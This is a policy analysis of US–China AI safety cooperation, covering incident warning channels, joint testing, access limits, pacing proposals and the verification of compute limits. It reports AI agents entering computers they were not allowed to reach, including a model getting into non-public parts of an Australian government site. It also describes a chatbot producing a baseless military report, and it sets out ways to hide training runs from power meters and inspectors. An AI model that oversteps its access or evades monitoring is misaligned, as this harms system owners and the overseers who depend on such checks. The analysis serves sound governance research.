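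Concordia AI's report gives a more favorable figure, with five of ten leading developers publishing safety results alongside at least one release in the past year (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). The two counts are compatible. A company that published results for one of its fifty models would count as a success in Concordia's tally but add 49 failures to SemiAnalysis's, which also covers earlier years, when fewer people expected such tests.

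Companies may test more than they publish. DeepSeek reportedly runs internal evaluations of frontier risks and keeps the results private. Lee suggests that developers give these risks less attention partly because a model that breaks the rules on politically sensitive content can endanger a company's business now, while a catastrophe may never happen.

Z.ai has gone further than most. In 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promised to assess severe risks and publish how they would manage them. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those promises by October 2025. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Much of the visible Chinese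 work on frontier risks depends on Concordia AI, a small organisation that employs five of the framework's eight named contributors and also helped the Shanghai laboratory write its risk framework.

### The White House, Congress and the laboratories

The Trump administration dislikes AI regulation. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety. That September, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China has since signed the US-backed Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific rules, so the two governments agree on deregulation, at least on paper.

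But the same administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos when it feared what the models could do. It seems to object to standing rules more than to intervention. Beijing may therefore find it easier to interest Washington in addressing a particular dangerous capability than in adopting a general code of conduct.

Congress has been less willing to leave AI unregulated. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Many members also want tighter export controls on China than the White House has adopted. The analysts who brief congressional committees mostly treat AI as a security competition, according to Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026).

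The leading laboratories talk about loss of control far more than the president does. Anthropic warned investors about existential dangers in its share prospectus, and in September OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies agreed on shared safety standards. Both companies are still building stronger models, which gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt the warnings. The laboratories also cannot commit the US government to anything, so their warnings are a poor guide to what American negotiators will offer.

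### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. The details and timetable were vague at the time, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Xi promoted the proposal at that autumn's APEC summit, and the organization gained its founding members in July 2026.

Beijing may want a forum for shared rules. Few countries have their own frontier AI developers, and the organisation could give the others a say in how companies build and use AI, as well as training and access to the technology. Xi has called for global governance based on consensus, and China supports two UN initiatives on AI.

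The other reading is that Beijing wants influence. The organisation is based in Shanghai, and China's commerce ministry has promised members extra help with technology exports. Countries that come to depend on Chinese models may also support Chinese positions on technical standards. Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees the power to write rules as geopolitical leverage. Washington sees it that way too. Its 2025 AI Action Plan told agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

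Both readings can be true, since governments often seek influence by providing something others want. A better test of the organisation's value for safety would be whether it adopts rules that constrain China's own developers. Even if it did, it would do little for US–China cooperation while Washington opposes global rules.

### What unofficial dialogue has shown

Chinese and American experts have found more common ground than their governments. The Brookings Institution and CISS have held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. Private foundations pay for the talks, which continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Participants also wrote a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

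Scientists from both countries met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself autonomously and helping to develop weapons. Contacts now extend to companies too. In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

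These talks show that experts from the two countries can describe the same danger in the same words. They are weaker evidence of what most experts believe, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend. At a Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable model, partly because the two sides perceive risk differently (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

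Agreement among experts also does not commit either government. Some participants advise officials, but they cannot give orders to a ministry or a company. China Focus found no US mechanism for adopting the glossary's definitions in official standards. Chinese experts often work closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but leaves Americans unsure whether they are hearing a personal opinion or a government position. But Lee judges that China's frontier-risk specialists have far less authority than its security and industrial ministries. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued at the October event that official talks matter because Chinese institutions need a signal from senior leaders before they can engage fully.

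## Which kinds of cooperation need access to the other side's models?

Officials and researchers are discussing five main kinds of cooperation, and only joint testing requires one country to let the other use its models. For the other four, the two governments mostly need to share information, such as when an accident has happened, who may order a strike, and how a laboratory checks a model for dangerous abilities. Beijing could take part in those four while keeping the weights of all its new models in China.

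| Kind of cooperation | What each side must disclose | Access to the other side's models | Do access limits obstruct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of incidents | What happened, whether it is over and who can answer questions | None | Hardly, though export controls might cover a few technical details |
| Keeping humans in charge of nuclear and other military decisions | Which decisions need a human, and what that person must do | None | No |
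| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | Which abilities are too dangerous to release, and how developers should guard weights | None | No; withholding weights is one way to do it |
| Exchanging methods for testing and safeguarding models | Test designs and safety procedures | None | Slightly; some researchers may need a licence |
| Jointly testing models | Test questions, results and usually the model | API for simple tests, weights or something close to them for thorough ones | Yes, at present more on the American side |

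The September agreement requires little access because its aims are modest. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the AI dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Neither government has to look inside the other's models to take them.

### Warning each other of incidents

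For an incident channel, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua recommends naming contact points, agreeing on how to classify incidents and writing emergency procedures. He told Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that the two countries don't have to trust each other first, but only have to accept that both are vulnerable.

Classification may be the hardest of Sun's three tasks. Bessent proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, but according to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu, nobody has settled who decides whether an incident is that serious. If the agent's home country decides, its officials will be tempted to call the incident minor.

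Suppose a Chinese logistics company sets 80 AI agents to look for cheaper freight routes, and some of them break into the computers of an American port. The Chinese side would have to pass on the following information.

| When | What the Americans need to know | Might Beijing withhold it as controlled technology? |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | That a company's agents are responsible; which computers they have reached; whether the company has stopped them; whom to call | No |
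| First day | The software flaw they used; what they read, copied or changed; which passwords they took; whether anything is still running | Possibly the flaw |
| First week | A record of the agents' actions; the task the company gave them; why its safeguards failed; what it has changed since | Possibly the parts that show how the company coordinates its agents |

The list omits the model's weights because the port can repair its systems without them. If American investigators wanted to reproduce the attack, the company could rerun it in China and send them the results, or let them use the model under supervision through an API.

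China's October draft would not restrict most of this information. A description of one flaw is not a flaw-finding system, so the draft's controls on AI for hacking would not obviously cover it. Any malicious code the agents wrote would already be on the port's machines. Beijing might still not disclose a flaw that its own spies could use, as Washington might not in the same position, but the reason would be espionage rather than export control.

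The company's record of the agents' actions is harder to share. A system of 80 agents is above the draft's threshold of 60, so it could count as restricted technology, and a full record might reveal how it works. But the Americans would need some of that record to believe the first message, because a government that had ordered the break-in itself could also blame a company's runaway agents. The Chinese side could send only the times, network addresses and commands. The port could compare these with its own records, and they would reveal little about how the company built its system.

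A real case suggests that slow companies and offices would cause more trouble than export controls. In June 2026, an OpenAI model that was researching Australian healthcare costs reached parts of a government statistics site that Australia says were not public, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based mainly on press reports and OpenAI's account, gives these dates:

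- June 18: the model gets into the system.
- Mid-August: OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier activity.
- September 10: OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible.
- September 11: somebody reads the email.
- September 15: the agency informs Australia's signals intelligence service.
- September 22: the agency first asks OpenAI for details.

Australia is an American ally, and there is no sign that secrecy rules delayed the warning. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Kobie (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the slow disclosure. By late September the two sides still disagreed about one of the first-day questions, whether the model had written files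 to an internal server.

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have prevented most of that delay, because OpenAI did not know for about eight weeks what its model had done. For the line to work, both governments would have to make companies monitor their agents closely and report suspected break-ins immediately, before fully understanding them. Lim and Kok note that the American proposal has no role for the private sector. They also note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

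### Keeping humans in charge of military decisions

A rule about human control would require each government to state which decisions it reserves for people and, if the rule is to mean much, what those people must know and how long they must have before they approve a machine's recommendation. The other side would learn something about military procedure but nothing about how any model works. Beijing's proposal to prohibit exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, which Global Times listed among the October measures, therefore doesn't affect this kind of cooperation.

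Wang recounts an incident, reported by CNN, that shows what such rules might need to contain. In spring 2026, during the US–Iran conflict, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the operation called off. CNN cited four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

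If the account is accurate, people were involved at every stage, so the operation would probably have satisfied all three versions of the understanding that Bessent described in November. It nearly went wrong because they believed an AI-generated claim. Requiring people to confirm such claims from another source before acting would have been more useful than requiring human involvement. The two militaries could agree to this without showing each other any software.

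### Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors

To keep dangerous models away from terrorists, each government has to control its own developers. The two sides would need to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish, how well developers must protect model weights from theft, and how they should screen API customers. They might also warn each other about particular groups. American officials would not need access to Chinese models for any of this, and they would probably favor tighter limits on who can use them.

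Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that countries could even develop common methods for securing model weights while each company keeps its own arrangements secret. Governments have done something similar with encryption, working out international standards together and building their own systems to meet them.

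Preventing theft solves only part of the problem, because a terrorist can simply download models like Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot put online. Bessent's proposed protocol would achieve little if it covered theft but not publication, and China's October draft offers automatic licences for publication. From Washington's point of view, the obstacle to this kind of cooperation is therefore that Beijing restricts the release of weights too little.

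### Exchanging methods for testing and safeguarding

The obvious worry about sharing safety research is that the rival will use it to build stronger models. Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, examined this worry area by area. They identified four ways in which cooperation could backfire:

- work meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable everywhere;
- the rival's abilities improve more than one's own;
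- the work exposes secrets from another field, such as the weak points of a power grid;
- the partner abuses the arrangement, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then assessed four areas of technical work against these risks. They judged shared protocols, meaning written procedures and good practice, to be one of the safer areas because these mostly record what both sides already know. One such protocol could define an AI incident and set rules on which incidents companies must report and to whom. Research on verification also carries fairly low risk because verification methods can often confirm a claim about a system without revealing much else.

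Cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations is harder. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train a more dangerous model. An evaluation, or test of what a model can do, often depends on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Testers adopted the phrase, and some developers built it into their products. A government that shared its best elicitation techniques for a hacking test might therefore help its rival build a model that is better at hacking.

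The risk also varies within each area. Sharing software that runs tests and records the scores, such as the British government's Inspect, reveals very little. Testing a model for biased statements requires no military secrets, but testing whether it can attack a country's water supply might.

These rankings are the group's judgements and aren't based on measurements. The study compares risks but doesn't estimate how much each kind of cooperation would improve safety, so the least risky areas could also be the least useful. No author lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese group might have worried more about other risks, such as American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

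The article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* turns similar reasoning into a rule for negotiators. Its authors, Knight and Singer, want the two countries to share how they look for risks without sharing what they find. (Scott Singer also worked on the study by Bucknall and colleagues, so it is no surprise that the two agree.)

In their example from biology, researchers with different levels of expertise work in a secure laboratory, some with help from an AI model. The organisers measure whether the model helps them make a dangerous compound faster or more accurately than published literature would. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless task can stand in for the dangerous one. They would not reveal the prompts that got the model to help, or the knowledge that would take the model past the danger threshold.

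Knight and Singer make a similar distinction for safeguards. They would allow discussion of tools added around a finished model, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do, but rule out anything that requires access to the model's inner workings. They would also include experts from outside government, including members of the China AI Safety and Development Association.

Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a broader proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he assumes that neither government will accept a binding agreement soon and that each will reduce risks only when it sees a benefit for itself. He thinks the two can still help each other reduce risks more effectively. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent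 more capable. If a technical exchange seemed too risky, officials could discuss general approaches instead.

Sheehan thinks each side would learn from the other. American researchers have worked on frontier safety longer, but Chinese regulators have four years' experience of making developers register and test their models. He also warns against treating safety as something to trade for looser chip controls, because a government that tests its models only as a concession won't test them well.

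Both proposals fit easily with access limits, since the October draft allows for joint research, standards work and published papers. But both rely on exchanging methods, which teaches each side to test its own models and provides little evidence about the other's. Sheehan answers that experts can tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. They probably can, but a well-informed scientist from a state laboratory may not know what DeepSeek did before its last release, and Chinese companies publish few of their results.

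The rule about methods and findings would also need an exception for emergencies. If American testers discovered that a widely used Chinese open model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, withholding that finding from Beijing would not make anyone safer.

### Joint testing

"Joint testing" can require very different levels of access. In the version that requires the least, each country runs the same agreed test on its own models and the two exchange scores. Neither country hands over a model, but each has to trust the other's scores. The comparison of testing practices that Bessent expected from the dialogue would require them to share even less.

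With API access, foreign testers can check for themselves whether a model refuses to help with a weapon and whether known tricks get around the refusal. However, the developer sees every question and can filter the exchange or secretly substitute a more cautious version of the model. To find out what a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards, testers need the weights or a supervised session on the developer's machines with the safeguards off.

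Governments will therefore resist thorough joint testing more than any other kind of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a joint exercise may give the partner privileged access to both the model and the testing system, and that a hostile partner could compromise either. American and British government institutes have tested models together, but the two countries are allies.

China's draft would complicate thorough joint tests but not rule them out. API access would need no licence, but sending the unpublished weights of a restricted model to an American laboratory would, and the ministry has not explained whether a safety test would count as joint research. The American testers could avoid the question by working on the company's computers in Hangzhou, so that the weights never left China.

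American limits on access are currently the greater obstacle to joint testing. While the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force, no Chinese scientist could lawfully test either model, even through an API, and Mythos remained off limits to them afterwards. Americans can download many of China's best models and test them without permission. Fair joint testing would therefore require a much larger concession from Washington than from Beijing, which may be why American officials talk about comparing methods instead.

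### Do access limits damage cooperation?

One argument against access limits is that they would make independent testing harder. US government researchers reported how easily they could get around the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model whose weights anyone could download. If Beijing stopped such releases, foreigners would have to rely on what Chinese companies told them or on tests through an API, which the companies could monitor and influence.

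Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's account, argued much the same in October while defending the draft. It said that testing a large model costs far less than training one, and that open weights let researchers around the world look inside models and improve safety tools cheaply. By that reasoning, closing the weights would leave safety judgements to the few companies able to train such models.

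This is a good argument against a ban on open releases, which Beijing has not imposed. Outsiders would be worse off only if officials began to refuse the automatic licences that the draft offers for future releases. They would then be in the same position that Chinese researchers are already in with Mythos. That would hurt safety research, but it would hardly be a reason for Washington to call off talks.

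Opponents of the limits also expect them to erode trust. There is some evidence for this from the American side. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the obstacles to cooperation include the exclusion of Chinese bodies from the international network of AI safety institutes and Washington's decision to put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List. They add that some American experts say export controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance. Those measures removed specific partners and meetings, which harms cooperation more directly than a general loss of goodwill.

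The official talks have held up better than the argument about trust would predict. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless, according to Lim and Kok, but He Lifeng still met Bessent in New York twelve days later. Wang reported that the American trade representative had made clear that chip controls were not on the agenda. The two governments seem able to keep talking because they keep their disputes about access out of the talks. That works for an incident channel, but it would be much harder for a joint test, because the two sides would have to discuss access.

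The fear of prosecution is the weakest part of the case so far. It rests mainly on one unnamed source's account of a possible new national security offence, and the October announcement did not include that offence. The text Xinhua published also does not list conversations at conferences among the transfers that companies must register.

A cautious engineer might still decline an invitation to speak, since the ministry can add to that list and some leading AI staff reportedly already need permission to travel. There is no good public evidence that Chinese researchers have withdrawn from safety discussions for this reason, but people who stay away out of fear rarely say so publicly. Beijing would lose nothing if the ministry gave a short written assurance that discussing test methods is not an export.

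### Could access limits make cooperation easier?

Supporters of access limits point out that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, keeping its weights private would protect Americans as well as Chinese. China's commerce ministry gives a similar reason for its controls.

The argument is sound for a dangerous model, but the draft's criteria for large models don't measure danger. A huge, harmless model would need a licence, while a small one that specialised in dangerous biology might not, unless its developer had trained it on data the state considers important. For the controls to work as a safety measure, officials would have to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and refuse the licence if it had them. Huang Li's proposed list of models whose weights nobody may publish is closer to that than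 anything in the draft.

Secrecy can also worsen the security dilemma that Mythos has already created. Withholding a model's weights reassures a rival only if the rival learns something about what the model can do and who may use it. The incident channel and exchanging test methods could provide a little of that information, so limits on access make both more necessary.

Supporters of the limits can also argue that a government has to control its developers before it can promise anything on their behalf. Washington has shown that it can halt access to two leading models with a single letter. In 2024, Beijing could hardly have assured Washington that no Chinese company would publish a dangerous model, because it had no procedure to stop a release. A licence requirement would create one, and the new register already gives the ministry a record of who intends to transfer what.

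That control would be enough to back promises about what leaves the country. Beijing could use export licences to enforce a promise not to release the weights of models that fail an agreed biological test. Washington would need a similar power over American developers, since its November rule repealed the export control on unpublished weights. But neither government could use export law to back promises about what its companies do at home, such as testing every model properly, keeping their agents from breaking into foreign computers or reporting a break-in within the hour. The company in the freight example could have broken into the American port without exporting anything.

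## Could either side check that the other was keeping an agreement?

An incident channel is easy to check, because somebody either answers or doesn't. A limit on training would be much harder to check. It would slow progress that each country badly wants, and the evidence of a breach would be inside the other country's guarded buildings. Neither Washington nor Beijing could verify such a limit today without sending inspectors into the other's data centres, and even inspectors might miss a small hidden site.

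The more a promise costs, the better the checking has to be. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a simple rule from the theory of inspections. A rational cheat goes ahead when

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty).

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain from it equals the penalty, but the chance must be 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expected a secret model to give it a lasting military lead would see the gain as very large. The penalty might be little more than the end of the agreement, since no one could impose a fine on either country.

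### Proposals to slow frontier development

The most demanding promise under discussion is to slow the development of frontier models. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary, because they worried that AI would soon do most of the work of building its own successors. Anthropic had said in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and had become the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

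The signatories left open what "pacing" would involve. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause and wants Washington to keep its chip controls while it talks to Beijing.

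Washington could adopt some of these measures without checking on China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates the American lead at about eight months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead, but a wait for every new model would gradually use it up. Washington would then want China to wait too, but a waiting period is very hard to check from outside because a rival would need to know when a company finished training a model and what its staff then used it for.

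OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit on November 30. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before going further. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

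perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. A lower score means better prediction.

Four days later Anthropic published its own figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error, often without getting better at predicting text. Gaming would be an even bigger problem between rival governments. A tester needs the probabilities inside the model, and a developer that wanted to look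 compliant could hand over a version trained to predict badly.

In the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), analysts at the left-leaning think tank wanted the September talks to take up the subject. They proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
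- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control;
- a statement by the two presidents.

The governments agreed to set up a channel and a dialogue, but neither September text mentions pacing. On September 8, Bessent had already rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that Washington must first prove that any rules bind American companies, and called for third-party audits. The Center for American Progress treats the post as a sign of Beijing's conditions. Each side was expressing doubt that the other would comply. Good verification could address that doubt, but it wouldn't help if either government simply didn't want to slow down.

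### What the main methods can detect

Satellites are the easiest method because they can be used without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), equivalent to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site can be recognised by its cooling plant, which is unusually large for a building of that size. A site with 1,000 chips has chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from one public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined government could conceal 10,000 chips and perhaps, with difficulty, 100,000.

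Another approach is to count the chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to trace because few companies make the parts, but inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories. They would have to look outside China too. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips it reached through cloud services in Thailand.

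A chip can also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several known servers, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor for existing chips in under two years. Beijing would have to trust the processor, though, and Chinese fears of tampering have already held up purchases of Nvidia's H200.

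Inspectors inside a declared data centre could count the chips and install cameras and meters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter alone could reveal training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Answering users' questions produces no such pattern. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

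Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, it also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93–267%. These results are encouraging for such a cheap device, but they come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. A meter also can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

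Inspectors could make forbidden training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart favour one option in which a group of, say, 128 chips could communicate freely with each other but would have only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. That connection could still carry answers to users, but it would be too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange when training a big model together.

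Testing a model shows what it can do without relying on the developer's account of its training, but it can't show how much compute the developer used. It also comes too late to stop a developer from building a dangerous model.

People can reveal things that instruments miss, such as a secret project or a faked log. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim. Amodei's evaluators with employee-like access would serve a similar purpose. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the White House has advocated similar steps across the industry. But American evaluators at an American company won't reassure Beijing much, and a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to Washington would take a far greater personal risk than an American whistleblower in a domestic scheme.

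Most of the technical methods for checking compliance are not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority needed years of research, and IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on the problem. Physical access can often replace missing technology, so an agreement reached soon would need more intrusive inspections than one reached later.

### Could a country hide a forbidden training run?

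If the two governments banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in China's October draft, a run at that limit would need roughly 20,000 H100 chips for 740 days. The chips would draw 32 MW, at 1.6 kilowatts each including cooling. The chip count uses Parshall's assumptions that an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, that training uses 40% of this capacity, and that the chips never stop. At that rate, each chip completes about 5 × 10²² operations in 740 days.

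The longer a cheat can spend on a training run, the fewer chips it has to hide. But a developer who takes too long falls behind others who start later with better chips and methods. Parshall puts the longest run worth starting at about four and a half months at today's rate of progress, and at two years under a strict agreement that slowed the whole field. A successful agreement would therefore let a cheat train for longer with fewer chips.

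| Size of run (operations) | Over two years | Over four and a half months |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 200 chips, 0.3 MW | 1,100 chips, 1.7 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 2,000 chips, 3 MW | 11,000 chips, 17 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 20,000 chips, 32 MW | 107,000 chips, 170 MW |

China could spare 20,000 chips to break an agreement. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to the country, without naming their owners, and 20,000 would be less than 2% of those. Many are probably weaker than an H100, in which case cheating would take more of them.

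If the two-year run of 10²⁷ took place at a single site, the site would be well above the size that satellites usually find. The operator could hide the chips' power use by putting them inside a large factory, but only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to mask 32 MW, assuming, as Parshall does, that the factory must use at least five times as much electricity as the chips. Authorities already closely document such sites, which include refineries and steel mills. Putting the chips under the sea is possible in principle, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that it would be much harder than the alternatives, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

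A more promising way to hide a run is to split it among many small sites that exchange updates occasionally. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, an operator using groups of 16 chips would need about 131 sites. Parshall counts some 235,000 places in the United States that could hide one. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of them, the chance of missing every hidden site is about (1 − f)¹³¹. This falls to 5% when f is 2.3%, or roughly 2,650 visits a year for two years. That is manageable, since American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. But a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would take about 24,000 visits a year over the same period.

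These figures describe a government searching its own territory, with honest electricity records and the right to enter buildings. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have those advantages in the other's country. A cheating government could falsify the records or put the chips on a military base, and it's hard to imagine either country letting foreign inspectors enter any of 235,000 buildings.

A government could therefore probably hide a run of 10²⁶ operations if it had two years. It would struggle to hide one of 10²⁷ in that time, though the other side couldn't rule it out, and hiding one completed in four and a half months would be much harder. But better training methods now cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁶ in two years, so the governments would have to keep lowering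 the limit, and lower limits are harder to enforce. Some proposals start much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, which about 20 chips could complete in two years.

### What access limits change

Released weights let a rival examine a model without asking for access. American testers can train a downloaded Chinese model further on a dangerous task to measure how dangerous it could be. They can also count its parameters, which helps them estimate the compute used to train it. If Beijing stopped open releases, Washington would lose this source of evidence and rely more on espionage. IFP already wants American intelligence agencies to devote more effort to Chinese AI companies.

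Losing access to published weights would matter most for an agreement about what companies may release. It would matter much less for a limit on training, because published weights are evidence only about the models a company chose to publish. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models, so nobody outside the company could have tested them beforehand. Amodei's speed limit would also apply mostly to models used inside a laboratory. A government could keep every published model available for download and still break that kind of rule.

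Beijing has much less of this evidence because the strongest American models are closed. If an agreement limited capability, Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for inspections or supervised tests.

### Showing compliance without showing the model

Both governments would find inspections hard to accept. An inspector might learn about military projects, customers' data or a company's training methods, and a map of a data centre could help a saboteur. American companies, which IFP says can't yet protect their weights from the best state-backed thieves, would be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors. Beijing would risk revealing how well Huawei's chips perform. China's October draft would also restrict technology for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which an inspector would be examining in a large data centre.

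Researchers have suggested several ways to limit what the inspector learns:

- A power meter outside the computers records when they seem to be training but not what they are learning.
- A company keeps a log of its work, and inspectors re-run a small sample in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.
- A sealed part of a chip runs a test that both sides have approved. It releases the score and keeps the weights and questions hidden.
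- An AI inspector examines secret records, reports only whether the company broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

The last three all require a machine that both governments trust, and that may be the hardest part. The best-known sealed computing system for AI chips comes from Nvidia, an American company, so Beijing would probably distrust it, just as Washington would distrust a Chinese one. Both sides would also have to trust how an AI inspector was trained. Building the facilities would be easier. IFP cites estimates of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre and $277–345 million for a full-sized one, which is very little compared with what the companies spend on compute.

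Until such tools exist, the fallback is to switch chips off. MIRI's draft treaty would require this wherever inspectors couldn't be confident of how a data centre was using its chips. Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is calculating, but the rule would also stop harmless work. IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" could in practice mean pausing.

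### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963, less than two months after signing the hotline memorandum, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted about seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The treaty covered the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and the United States developed satellites and other sensors under Project Vela to watch for them.

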